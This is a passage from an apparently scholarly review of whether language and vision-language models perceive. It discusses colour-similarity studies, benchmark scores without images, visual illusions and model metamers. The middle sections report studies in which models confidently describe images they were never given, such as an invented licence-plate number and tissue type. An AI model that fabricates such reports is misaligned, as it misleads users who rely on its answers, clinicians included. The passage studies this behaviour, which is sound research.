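These weak scores are compatible with the strong correlations that Marjieh and colleagues found. A prompt for a colour comparison specifies what to compare, whereas a measure of overall activity also reflects everything else about a phrase, and "shark skin" is more closely related to fish than to grey. Loyola and colleagues still trained a simple classifier to sort descriptions into warm and cool colours with 96.7 per cent accuracy from one layer of the model Mistral-7B, though this result is less impressive because many of the descriptions contain a word like "blue".

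### Telling a model to see or hear

The prompt also matters in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025). Wang, Isola and Cheung gave text-only Qwen3 models captions of pictures and sound clips, instructed them to "see" or "hear" what each caption described, and let them continue the text. They compared the models' activity with that of DINOv2, a vision encoder given the pictures, and BEATs, an audio encoder given the sounds.

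Their measure compares nearest neighbours. For each caption, they listed the k other captions that produced the most similar activity in the language model. For the matching picture, they listed the k pictures that produced the most similar activity in the vision encoder. The alignment is the average proportion of items that the two lists share:

alignment = (1/n) × Σᵢ |Tᵢ ∩ Vᵢ| / k

Here n is the number of caption–picture pairs, Tᵢ is the list for caption i and Vᵢ is the list for picture i. If k is 10 and a pair's two lists share three items, the pair scores 0.3. With 1,024 pairs, as in the main set of pictures, unrelated lists would score about 0.01.

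When the largest model generated 128 tokens, the instruction to see increased its alignment with the vision encoder and reduced its alignment with the audio encoder. The instruction to hear had the opposite effect. Neither instruction helped when the model processed the caption without continuing it.

The generated text shows why. For the caption "Nasi goreng Pattaya", a fried rice dish, the model without an instruction wrote about Thailand and neighbouring countries, and the caption's nearest neighbours included one about a lizard in Sri Lanka. When told to see, the model wrote about rice, omelette and sauce, and the nearest neighbours were other foods. Alignment fell when the researchers removed the sensory words from such continuations. It also fell when they added ten random visual words to the captions, so the details had to suit the scene to improve alignment.

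In another test, Qwen3-14B answered 2,334 yes-or-no questions about pictures from captions alone. Telling it to imagine seeing the scene raised its score from 64.78 to 67.14 but did not improve its calculation or translation.

The word "perceive" in the title is too strong for these results, because the language model received no pictures or sounds. The instruction led it to generate a fuller description, which then became part of its input. People can likewise imagine much of a dish correctly from its name on a menu without having seen it.

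### Where text-only models match people less well

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, compared human and model ratings of 4,442 words. Some ratings concerned emotion or how easy something is to imagine. Others concerned how much people experience a thing through each sense, or through actions with each part of the body. The median correlations with people were:

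| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, salience and mental visualisation | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Senses and actions | 0.35 | 0.57 |

GPT-3.5, trained only on text, did particularly badly at rating how much people experience things by sight, with a correlation of 0.27. GPT-4 reached 0.76. It improved most on ratings closely related to vision, which suggests that training on images helped, although the two models also differ in other ways. *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025) reports that the published version of the study added a second text-only model, PaLM, and a second image-trained model, Gemini. The match with people was again weaker for the senses, and weakest for movement.

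Marjieh and colleagues found no special benefit from images for colour. But their task was to compare two colours, which text can identify by code or name. Writers seldom mention how much people rely on sight or touch when dealing with a flower, so text may be a poorer guide to that.

A poor match between a system's similarity ratings and people's is at most weak evidence that the system does not perceive. The people in these studies rated their own experience, and an animal or robot with different senses would give different ratings if it were able to rate. A perfect match would not show that a model perceives either, because the model could learn to predict people's ratings from more examples.

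### What people born blind know about seeing

Some people know a lot about a sense they lack. *Language captures rich information about perceptibility* (LNU, Pernell and colleagues, 2024), a study from Marina Bedny's group at Johns Hopkins University, compared how sighted adults and adults blind from birth judged how likely someone was to see or hear a thing. The scenarios varied how far away the thing was, whether the person glanced or stared, and, for seeing, how big the thing was. The two groups gave highly consistent answers, which also correlated highly with those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models, however, underestimated how well people can perceive.

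Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people born blind understood and responded to the concept of colour much as sighted people did. Marjieh and colleagues suggest that language can supply such knowledge, since the models they tested recovered much of it from text.

A blind woman may know that orange is closer to red than to blue, and that a person across the street would miss a small bird at a glance, though she sees neither the colour nor the bird. The same knowledge in a language model therefore can't by itself show that the model perceives colours. The comparison is inexact because she has other senses. Xu and colleagues note that people can learn by touch about things others learn by sight, which a text-only model can't do.

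Partial colour blindness also shows that people can know about colours without being able to discriminate all of them. In *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness*, Jonauskaite, Camenzind and colleagues (2021) asked 64 red-green colour-blind men and 66 other men to match 12 colours with 20 emotions. The two groups' associations correlated at 0.82 when the colours were presented as words and 0.80 when they were presented as patches. The colour-blind men had most of the usual associations even though they could not tell apart all the colours that people with typical colour vision can.

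*Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that if the concepts of models with and without sensory training do not differ measurably, there is little basis for claiming that the sensory connection matters. That is reasonable when the question is whether language models are good models of human concepts. For perception, however, there is a measurable difference that tests of concepts omit. If someone changes the colour of a lamp, a sighted person can respond to the change, but a text-only model cannot until someone types a description of it.

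### Words, codes and lights

The experiments above involve two tasks, judging the similarity of colour words and of colour codes. Seeing colours lets people do a third, telling apart two lights in front of them.

When a text-only model judges "red" and "orange" to be similar, no coloured thing is acting on it through a sensor. It therefore does not perceive colour on the dispositional or constancy view. The same is true on the functional-history view, even if training gave the model's states the function of tracking colours. On the mimicry view, the training text is enough to explain the answer. The quality-space view is the most favourable to attributing perception, but the similarities still do not show that the model's state is sensory.

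Colour codes look more like stimuli because they are numerous and vary in small steps. This is of limited help on Rosenthal's version of the quality-space view, which starts from the smallest differences a perceiver can detect. People would probably see no difference between #FF0000 and #FE0000, but a model receives them as different strings of characters and could easily report that they differ. In a space built from such discriminations, every code would be just distinguishable from the next, and the space would not resemble a human colour space. The human-like pattern appears only when the model rates similarity, and Rosenthal distrusts similarity ratings even in people.

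The other positions apply to hex codes much as they do to words. Training may have kept states that connect #FFA500 with "orange" because those states helped predict web page text. Mimicry, combined with some arithmetic, also explains the ratings well.

A text-only model can't attempt the task with the lights. If engineers gave it a light sensor and it succeeded, then on the dispositional view it would perceive the lights, provided they had also made it ready to act in response to them. A researcher could start building a quality space from stimuli the model actually discriminates, and human text would no longer explain why it responded to one light and not another. Someone who thinks perception requires constancy would want more, because a system can tell two lights apart by registering their intensity. A functional-history theorist would ask whether training had kept the relevant states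 because they tracked lights.

A system can also discriminate colours without having words for them, as the tomato sorter does when it responds differently to red and green light.

### Text as signal and text as testimony

Yetman (2025), in *Text as a source of perceptual signal*, challenges the assumption made so far that text is not a sensory input. Perception begins with receptivity to a source of signal, such as light, pressure waves or chemicals in the air. An animal that is receptive in the right way can, with further processing, perceive the world through that source. Yetman argues that text written by people also carries enough information about the world to be such a source, and that recent language models are receptive to it in the right way.

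He says his two claims entail only that a system's symbols can be connected to the world when text is its sole input, and he does not conclude that the models perceive. An eye is receptive to light, but whether its owner perceives anything depends on further processing. The remaining question is what processing would turn reading about a tomato into perceiving one.

A rival description is that text is testimony, from which a reader learns what other people have found out about the world. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) takes a similar view, holding that people have already connected words with things through their senses and social lives, and that a language model exploits those connections without having them itself. *Language writ large* likewise holds that language models completely lack the sensorimotor grounding that connects people's words with things.

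Text carries information on both descriptions, but they differ over what the writer contributes. A writer who mistakenly believes that a green tomato is red will describe it as red, whereas a photograph would show it as green whatever the photographer believed. On the testimony view, this is why someone can see a tomato in a photograph but only learn about it from a sentence.

Yetman could reply that not all text passes through somebody's judgement. An automatic weather station can send out "14 degrees" without anybody having believed it, so whether text is testimony depends on how it was produced. A weaker reply is that ordinary perception also depends on unreliable intermediate stages, such as a scratched lens. It is weaker because a lens does not form a view about the tomato and pass it on.

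### Text about a scene that is present now

Training text and prompt text affect a model differently. A sentence about a tomato in the training data slightly changed the model's weights, and that tomato probably no longer exists. A sentence typed into a prompt now causes a temporary state in the model, which can depend on a tomato currently on the table. If someone replaces the tomato with a lemon and types a new description, the model's output can change accordingly.

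Such descriptions can capture much of what matters to people about a scene. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) converted captions into lists of numbers, which predicted people's judgements of image similarity better than features computed from the images themselves. The paper notes that these judgements probably draw on more than perception. Captions may therefore do well because they name what is in the picture, so the result doesn't show that they preserve how the picture looks.

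Suppose that in the earlier test with red and green cards, an assistant types each card's colour into a text-only model. The model's output now depends on the card, so the mimicry argument is much weaker, as it was when a system had a camera. But the assistant saw the card and reported its colour, and we would not say that a person who hears the colour over the telephone has seen the card.

A meter that measures the light from the card and types a colour code could replace the assistant. The meter is a sensor, and no one's judgement would come between the card and the model. If the model also controlled an arm that picked up the red cards, the whole system would perceive them by Dilworth's definition, even though the language model receives only text. The definition requires the arm or some other way of acting on the cards.

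The constancy view's test is harder to pass. If the lighting varied and the meter also measured the table, the model might identify the card's surface by comparing the two readings, but it could be reasoning rather than perceiving. On the functional-history view, it would also matter whether the model had ever trained on such readings when its success depended on real cards.

The meter and the assistant differ in how the text came to depend on the card, not in its being text. A camera could write out a picture as a list of colour codes, one for each pixel, and that text would contain everything in the image file. A text-only model might make little of it, but only because its training had not prepared it to use a picture in that form.

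## Answers about images that were never supplied

A vision-language model's output often reads like a report of something the model has just seen, and it may read this way even when nobody has given the model an image. So when a model is given an image and answers correctly, we can still ask whether the image caused the answer.

Asadi and colleagues (2026) call the description of an absent image a mirage. In their MIRAGE study, they sent 200 questions about images, with no images attached, to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The questions covered 20 categories, such as chest X-rays, birds, number plates and floor plans, with ten questions in each. GPT-5 then judged the responses and counted each one as a mirage unless it mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty.

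The models readily described images they had not been given. Gemini-3-Pro gave the number on a Texas licence plate as BYR 3342 and said a crowd contained exactly 98 people. Asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, each with matching anatomical details. The models did this more often when they were told to rely on the visual evidence or that the message had one attachment, and less often in the companies' chat apps than through the programming interfaces used in the study.

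*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports similar behaviour in ten models that were given either a blank image or a real image other than the one the question was about. Depending on the model, 45 to 88 per cent of the responses were mirages.

No licence plate affected a sensor, so by Dilworth's definition Gemini-3-Pro did not perceive one. It is harder to say what these results imply about the same models when they are given an image.

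### Scores with and without images

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six benchmarks with the images removed. They left the prompts unchanged, including the instruction to answer from the image. They divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them.

Suppose a model scores 80 per cent with images and 60 per cent without, on questions with four options. Dividing one by the other gives 75 per cent, but this includes points that the model could have got by luck. If we subtract the 25 per cent expected from guessing, the share of the score that survives is

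(accuracy without images − chance) / (accuracy with images − chance) = (60 − 25) / (80 − 25) = 35/55 ≈ 64%

The same calculation works for the three benchmarks on which Asadi and colleagues give counts of correct answers without images. Chance is 25 per cent on their version of MMMU-Pro and 20 per cent on the other two:

| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Above-chance score that survives |
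|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 45% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 57% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 35% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 52% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 64% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 31% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 57% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 57% |
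| | Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 25% |

Asadi and colleagues write that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy that images added. These figures, which may come from separate runs, do not fully support that claim. On MicroVQA, Gemini-3-Pro scored 32.1 per cent without images and gained another 36.7 points with them.

Their most striking result concerns ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. They trained a small text-only model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on 100,000 of the practice questions without the X-rays. On held-out test questions, it outperformed both the leading multimodal models and human radiologists. Qwen2.5 was released about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test. It must have picked up regularities in how people wrote the questions and options. This is a serious fault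 in the benchmark, but a text-only model's score does not show whether other models use the images they receive.

Asadi and colleagues also told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and that it should take its best guess. Its accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks in the table than when they simply left the image out. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 subjects, better in 5 and equally well in 2. They suggest that the model operates in two ways, and that when the prompt doesn't mention that the image is missing, the model behaves as though it had an image and exploits subtler patterns in the text. They may be right, but the new prompt also asked for reasons, and an instruction to guess might make a model less thorough.

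Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning benchmarks by removing every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without its image. This cut MicroVQA from 1,042 questions to 240, MedXpertQA-MM from 2,000 to 514 and MMMU-Pro from 1,730 to 428. On the remaining questions, with images, GPT-5.1 scored 67.1 per cent on MMMU-Pro, 41.1 on MedXpertQA-MM and 15.4 on MicroVQA. The models' ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks.

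The cleaning also removes good questions. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right by luck on 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent, of the questions. All three models got the remaining questions wrong from the text, so any of them would score zero on those questions if it ignored the images and always gave the same answer to the same text. GPT-5.1's 15.4 per cent on MicroVQA is below chance, which suggests that misleading text still influenced it when it had the images. Asadi and colleagues say that the cleaned scores are useful only for comparing the models involved in the cleaning.

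### Why a high score without images is not proof of blindness

In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, Marcus takes the study as evidence that these models do not understand the visual world. Asadi and colleagues claim only that benchmark scores often fail to distinguish visual understanding from skilful inference without images. They say explicitly that they are not claiming models never use images.

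If a model scores 80 per cent on a 100-question test with images and 60 per cent without them, it must have answered between 20 and 40 questions correctly only when it had the images. It answered at least 40 correctly both times, and the scores don't show whether it used the images for those answers when it had them. A man who knows that his front door is green can name its colour with his eyes shut, but he still sees the colour when he looks at the door.

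A large drop in score when images are removed doesn't prove that a model uses them either. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues tested models on 175 medical questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. GPT-4o scored 3.4 per cent without images, below the 20 per cent expected from guessing, because it often refused to answer. GPT-5 scored 66.3 per cent with images and 37.7 per cent without.

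Gu and colleagues then replaced the four wrong options in each question with irrelevant ones from other questions. Without images, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 20 per cent, so its earlier success had depended on the particular options. With images, its accuracy rose to 90.9 per cent. The images therefore helped a great deal, even though the model had done better than chance without them when given the original options.

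### Changing the image and keeping the question

A more direct test is to keep the question the same, change the image and see whether the answer changes to match. Gu and colleagues did this with 40 questions, replacing each image with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3 to 51.7 per cent, and Gemini-2.5-Pro's from 80.8 to 47.5. Gu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on learned associations between images and answers, though they accept that some of the new images may have been harder to interpret. But a model that ignored the images would have repeated its old answers, most of which were now wrong, whereas GPT-5's answer matched the new image about half the time.

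Researchers can also change only the object that the question is about. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) replaced an object in each picture with a different one and asked whether the original object was there. The correct answer was always no, but Qwen3-VL-4B answered yes 27 per cent of the time and LLaVA-1.5-7B 63 per cent of the time.

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, combined several of these tests. They gave eight systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Most of these asked whether a particular finding, such as pneumonia, was present. When a system answered one of these correctly, the researchers replaced the X-ray with another patient's. In one condition, the correct answer for the new X-ray was the same as before, and in the other it was the opposite. An ideal system would never change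 its answer in the first condition and always change it in the second. The systems that received images changed the following percentages of their correct answers:

| System | New X-ray, same correct answer | New X-ray, opposite correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% |
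| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |
| RAD-DINO (image classifier) | 17.7% | 59.5% |

LLaVA-Med answered yes to everything, so the X-rays made no difference to its answers. Mistral's answers depended on the X-ray, but they changed almost as often when the finding stayed the same as when it changed. An image can therefore cause an answer even when its relevant feature does not. The first three systems changed their answers about twice as often when the correct answer changed as when it stayed the same, which is good evidence that something related to the finding affected them.

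When a new X-ray made their correct answers wrong, these three systems still kept about half of those answers. This does not show that the answers came from the question alone, because RAD-DINO, a purely visual system with a separate classifier for each finding, kept about 40 per cent of its correct answers. A system can keep an answer either because it ignores the new X-ray or because it misreads it.

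Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out the area a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. This changed 29.8 per cent of Gemma's correct answers, compared with 9.6 per cent when they blacked out an area of the same size elsewhere, usually its mirror image. For Qwen the figures were 17.5 and 13.5 per cent, so its answers depended only slightly more on the marked area than on the other.

Accuracy alone would have been misleading. A text-only version of MedGemma scored 55.3 per cent on the whole set, ahead of Mistral and LLaVA-Med. It scored 91.8 per cent on a group of questions for which the finding was always present, because it usually answered yes. When Lotfinia and colleagues repeated the swaps with a second collection of X-rays, each system showed the same general pattern.

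### Illusions that are no longer there

If a model outputs that one of the Müller-Lyer lines looks longer, its processing of the lines may resemble ours, or the model may have recognised a famous figure and repeated what people write about it. Altering the figure can help distinguish these explanations.

Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, altered ten well-known illusions so that they were no longer illusions. For instance, he drew the Müller-Lyer lines with plainly different lengths, and replaced a drawing that can look like a duck or a rabbit with an ordinary duck. Of the eight models he tested, the three best at recognising the original illusions, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, also reported most of the altered pictures as illusions.

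People do not make this mistake. The arrowheads change how long a line looks, but not by enough to hide a large difference, so people see that one line is longer. Ullman concludes that a model that says the lines are really equal is probably matching the picture to similar ones from its training. This explains the errors well, but the same models also called some of his simple control pictures illusions, so they may have been too ready to report illusions in general.

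In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026), Sun, Li and colleagues tested 15 models on 27 illusions. They altered each picture to reverse the correct answer, and asked two opposite questions about it, such as whether the lines were the same and whether they were different. A model had to answer both correctly. GPT-5 scored 91.7 per cent on the originals and 4.5 per cent on the altered versions. In control pictures without the arrowheads or other elements that cause the illusion, its score fell only from 96.6 to 52.2 per cent. Some of the changes were evidently hard for it to detect in any picture, but the familiar figures made its performance much worse.

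Memory does not explain every failure. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored only 10.7 per cent on the altered controls, so it probably had trouble detecting the differences. Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better on the altered illusions than on the originals.

On the size illusions, Sun and colleagues also told GPT-5 to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. Its score on the altered pictures rose by 64 points, but its score on the originals fell by 84. They interpret this as a switch from memory to visual analysis. But a model that had merely become more likely to answer "different" would also score higher on the altered pictures and lower on the originals. In terms of signal detection theory, the instruction may have changed the model's criterion for answering "different" more than its sensitivity to differences.

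Scientific American's *What Does an AI Do When It Sees an Optical Illusion?* describes an informal test that also provides evidence against pure recall. The computer engineer Dimitris Papailiopoulos put a blue filter over a photograph of sashimi, and GPT-4V still described the fish as pink, as people do. He had made the picture himself and nobody had posted it online, so the model could not have memorised it. But it could have based its answer on the usual colour of sashimi.

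Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, ran a more careful test with 300 new drawings of 25 illusions. Some drawings reversed the elements that cause the illusion, so that, for example, the other line should look longer. Others left those elements out. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 answered questions about how each picture looked and how it really was.

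When asked about appearance, the models often gave the answer that people give, even after the prompt had stated the truth. With extended reasoning, Sonnet chose the illusory side in 85 per cent of the answers that named a side. A fixed preference for the top or the left would have given 50 per cent, because the reversed drawings switched the sides. Watanabe found that the picture influenced the answers for 16 of the 25 illusions. One was the checker shadow, where Sonnet, if it picked a square, almost always picked the one that looks lighter to people. For four other figures, both models also gave the illusory answer to the control drawings. For instance, they reported a triangle in a figure whose corner pieces faced outwards and so did not suggest one.

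These results are harder to explain by memory of particular pictures, but they don't establish a human-like illusion. A model could detect which way the arrowheads point and recall which line people usually describe as longer. Watanabe acknowledges that the data cannot rule this out. When asked which line was actually longer, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1 per cent of the time. Its answers are more like those of someone who already knows the illusion, since a person seeing it for the first time would probably judge by appearance and get this question wrong.

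A stronger test would measure how much longer one line has to be before a model reports that the two look equal, and whether that difference varies with the angle of the arrowheads as it does for people. Training text is less likely to contain those measurements than to contain the usual description of the illusion. Watanabe tested only two models from one developer and collected no human answers to the new drawings.

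### Telling present input from generated content

People also report things that are not there. Someone who hallucinates a voice can still hear her friends, and Schellenberg would say that in the hallucination she employs a perceptual capacity without singling anything out. So a model that answers questions about an image it was never given hasn't thereby been shown never to perceive. But one might think a perceiver needs at least some ability to distinguish what it receives from what it generates itself.

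*Engineering Sentience* (Demin, Webb and colleagues, 2025) sketches a system with this ability. One network turns sensory data into representations, and a second estimates how likely each representation is to be correct. The rest of the system receives this estimate as a tag. The second network could learn by comparing one sense with another, or by checking whether the view changes as it should when the system moves. It could also try to predict the next representation from earlier ones, since hallucinations caused by random internal noise are often less predictable than signals from outside.

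Demin and colleagues offer this as part of an account of sentience, not as a condition for perceiving. They suggest that simple creatures such as insects cannot doubt their sensory signals. If insects still perceive, then perception does not require the ability to question one's own signals. It also cannot require that this ability never fail, since people sometimes mistake hallucinations for reality.

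Some vision-language models can already detect a missing or unsuitable image. In the X-ray study, Gemma declined every question about a finding when there was no image. When given a photograph of a cat instead of an X-ray, it usually answered that there was no chest. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* trained models to decline more reliably, which reduced the mirage rate to between 3 and 18 per cent. The trained models no longer described blank images but still described some images of the right kind that were not the ones in question. They also sometimes declined when they had the correct image. How often a model describes absent images therefore depends partly on whether its training rewarded declining, so the mirage rate is a poor measure of what the model perceives when it has an image.

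It is unclear whether anything inside a model during a mirage resembles a hallucination. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, suggest there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from patterns in the text. In the other, which they call a spurious image, it represents visual content that is not there. They studied responses from two open models that were given images. They labelled a response mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and non-mirage-like if it declined to answer without the image.

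Ben-Levi and colleagues rephrased questions about the same image to obtain pairs of responses with different labels. On radiology questions, a classifier that used the difference in the model's internal activity between the two responses was about 96 or 97 per cent accurate. This shows that the two kinds of response differ internally, but not that one involves a spurious image. The labels are also uncertain, as in the green door case, because an image can contribute to an answer the model would have given without it. Ben-Levi and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether the two kinds of mirage have different causes.

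Demin and colleagues' prediction test might not detect a mirage that consists only of likely words, because likely words are easy to predict. Checking the report against the camera's movement would be more useful. If a robot reports a cup on the table, it can turn its camera a few degrees to the left. A real cup will shift to the right in the image by an amount the robot can calculate in advance.

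## Same discriminations, different internal states

In 1981 Ned Block argued that two systems can respond in exactly the same way even though only one of them is intelligent. His example was a machine with stored answers. Only a finite number of conversations can fit into an hour of typing, and the programmers store every one in which the machine's side makes sense. Whenever a judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and outputs the next line. Its replies would be as good as an intelligent person's, but Block thought that all the intelligence in them would be the programmers'.

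A similar example works for perception. Suppose engineers replace the tomato sorter's network with a table that lists whether to push for every image the camera could produce. Even a camera with 100 pixels and 256 levels of brightness could produce 256¹⁰⁰ images, more than 10²⁴⁰, so nobody could build the table. But if it existed and matched the network's responses, the two sorters would push the same tomatoes. A table copied from a system with constancy would even pass the test with the grey and white cards, because it would cover every image, unlike a short list of cases.

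Dilworth holds that internal differences do not matter if the dispositions are the same. His 2005 reply concerns a later example of Block's, in which two computers do sums written in decimal notation. One calculates in decimal, while the other converts the numbers to binary, calculates, and converts the result back, with delays added so that both take the same time. Block concluded that mental states cannot be dispositions to respond, because the two computers have the same dispositions but go through different computational states. Dilworth denies that cognitive states are computational states. On his view, a system that turns two inputs of 2 into an output of 4 has done the sum, whichever notation it used. By the same reasoning, both tomato sorters perceive the tomatoes.

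This reply is persuasive for the two computers because both calculate the answer, unlike a table of sums. With more memory, either computer could add longer numbers, but the table would have no entries for them. Dilworth could say that the table therefore has different dispositions, but he would then have to count what a machine would do after someone enlarged it. He refused to count what the television system would do if someone wired it to shutters. A table that maps whole images directly to pushes also has no stage that represents redness or a surface. That matters to anyone who thinks perceiving involves a state representing the surface, but not to Dilworth.

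### People who receive only descriptions

In *Tackling the Pretty Hard Problem*, Schubert imagines cases that are closer to existing technology. Bob has gone deaf and wears glasses that pick up speech and other sounds through microphones and display written descriptions of them, so he can hold a conversation and remark on a noisy motorbike. Alice is blind, and her glasses play quiet spoken descriptions of the scene in front of her. Schubert calls them sensory mimics because Bob behaves as if he heard but has no auditory sensations, and Alice behaves as if she saw but has no visual ones.

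Bob and his glasses together receive the same sound as a person with normal hearing, so Schubert asks what is missing. He proposes that sensation requires a description to be joined, in working memory, with the stream of signals it came from. Bob gets the words "noisy motorbike" but never the pattern of sound. Schubert argues that moving the processing inside Bob's skull would not be enough. If surgeons implanted the processor and it somehow displayed its words to Bob's retinas, he would still hear nothing. Schubert concludes that engineers could probably build capable robots with or without sensations.

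His argument is about sensation and leaves open whether Bob perceives the motorbike. Dilworth allows a perceiver to use another device's sensors, so by his definition Bob perceives the motorbike if he gets ready to step out of its way. The match in behaviour is also incomplete. Schubert accepts that Bob would probably admit to having no sensations of sound if someone who knew about his deafness asked him. Descriptions also leave out detail, so if a researcher asked Alice to pick the closer match among three nearly identical blues, her glasses would have to murmur a measurement of each. The mimics show that different states can underlie ordinary competent behaviour, which is a weaker claim than Block's.

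*Powerful Qualities, Phenomenal Properties, and AI* (Coates, 2023), a chapter of the book *Artificial Dispositions*, distinguishes two claims about machines that run algorithms. "Weak AI" is the claim that such a machine could have every behavioural disposition that people have. "Strong AI" is the claim that it could also have all their mental properties.

An algorithmic machine behaves as it does because of an underlying system of dispositions, so it seems that any mental property that explains its behaviour must also be a disposition. Pain is a difficult case because what makes something pain seems to be how it feels, yet people take painkillers partly because of that feeling. A philosopher who thinks that all properties are ultimately dispositions will reject this view of pain, which helps Strong AI. Coates prefers the view that a quality can explain a disposition without being one. For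 example, a billiard ball rolls partly because it is spherical, although its shape is a geometric property. If feelings explain behaviour in a similar way, a machine might share our behavioural dispositions without sharing what explains them in us. Coates adds that this view may also be a problem for Weak AI.

A perceptual state need not be felt, so a machine could perceive without the felt experience that concerns Coates. But we can still ask whether its behavior shows that it has an unfelt perceptual state. If seeing a tomato is a state that explains why someone is ready to reach for it, the readiness alone does not show that the state is there, so we have to look at what produces the readiness.

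### Different images, the same activity

Nobody can test Block's machine. With actual systems, researchers can only show that two of them match over some range of stimuli, and the two may differ outside that range. One way to find such differences is to look for images that one system cannot distinguish.

A yellow light and a suitable mixture of red and green light look the same to people because they affect the three types of cone in the same way. Vision scientists call such physically different but indistinguishable stimuli metamers. A model metamer is an image or sound that produces nearly the same activity as another at a chosen stage of a neural network. Researchers make one as follows:

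1. They give the network a natural image, such as a photograph of a dog, and record the activity at the chosen stage, a.
2. They give it an image of random noise and record the activity at the same stage, a′.
3. They calculate the mismatch, ‖a′ − a‖ / ‖a‖, which is the distance between the two patterns of activity relative to the size of the original one.
4. They change every pixel of the noise slightly in the direction that reduces the mismatch, and repeat this many times. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

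Suppose an image has only two pixels and the chosen stage adds them up. A photograph with brightnesses (3, 5) gives 8. Noise of (1, 1) gives 2, which is 6 too low. If each step adds a quarter of the shortfall to both pixels, the noise becomes (2.5, 2.5), then (3.25, 3.25), and approaches (4, 4), which also gives 8. The later stages receive only the sum, so they cannot distinguish that image from the photograph.

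In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers from networks trained to recognise objects and asked people to sort them into 16 categories. They tested five standard networks and then five trained on larger sets of images. People had little difficulty with metamers from the early stages, but they recognised fewer from later stages and were close to chance at the last stages, where many of the images looked like noise. The networks still classified these images as they had classified the original photographs.

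Networks trained without labels gave similar results, as did two speech-recognition networks, whose late-stage metamers sounded like noise. The result was striking because four of the first five networks ranked among the top eleven on a benchmark for predicting brain responses. Adversarial training, which uses images altered slightly to fool the network, made the metamers easier for people to recognise, but they were still harder to recognise than natural images.

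Two systems can agree on photographs but disagree about metamers because photographs are a tiny and very regular part of all possible images. In the two-pixel example, suppose that the second pixel is always 2 units brighter than the first in a photograph. Then a sum of 8 can only come from (3, 5), so a network that adds the pixels will agree with a viewer who registers each pixel separately about every photograph. They disagree about (4, 4), which never occurs in a photograph. The viewer notices that the usual difference is missing, but the network can't distinguish (4, 4) from (3, 5) because both sum to 8.

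Feather and colleagues also found that the worse other networks were at recognising a network's metamers, the worse people were too, so much of what a network ignores seems to be peculiar to it. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues followed this up in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) by adjusting one image to suit several networks in turn. Late-stage metamers from single networks remained unrecognisable. Groups of convolutional networks, which process an image through small local filters, produced much clearer ones, while groups of transformers, which rely on attention, did less well. But Lukas and colleagues measured recognition with other networks instead of human participants, so their results are only indirect evidence about people.

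Metamers do not settle Block's dispute, because people and networks do not make the same discriminations. A person can easily tell a photograph of a dog from noise that has the same effect on a network. The experiments show that agreement on thousands of photographs is weak evidence of agreement in general. Confusing a photograph with noise does not show that a network fails to perceive, since people perceive colours even though they confuse lights that an animal with a fourth type of cone might distinguish.

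### Distinctions that do not reach the answer

Part of a vision-language model can tell stimuli apart even when the model's answers do not distinguish them. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared vision encoders with vision-language models built from them. Each model consisted of an encoder, a connecting layer and the language model Vicuna. The encoder's weights had not changed, so any difference in performance had to come from how the rest of the model processed the encoder's output.

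Several tasks involved matching. The model received one picture with a marked point and another with four points labelled A to D, and had to choose the corresponding point. To test the encoder alone, the researchers took the list of numbers it had produced for the marked point and chose whichever of the four points had the most similar list. For judging depth, they trained a small additional network to estimate distances from the encoder's output. These are the results for the encoder DINOv2:

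| Task | Guessing | Encoder | Whole model | Whole model with a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match a point across two images of one scene | 25% | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Match similar parts, such as the left legs of two animals | 25% | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Match parts with the same use, such as handles | 25% | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
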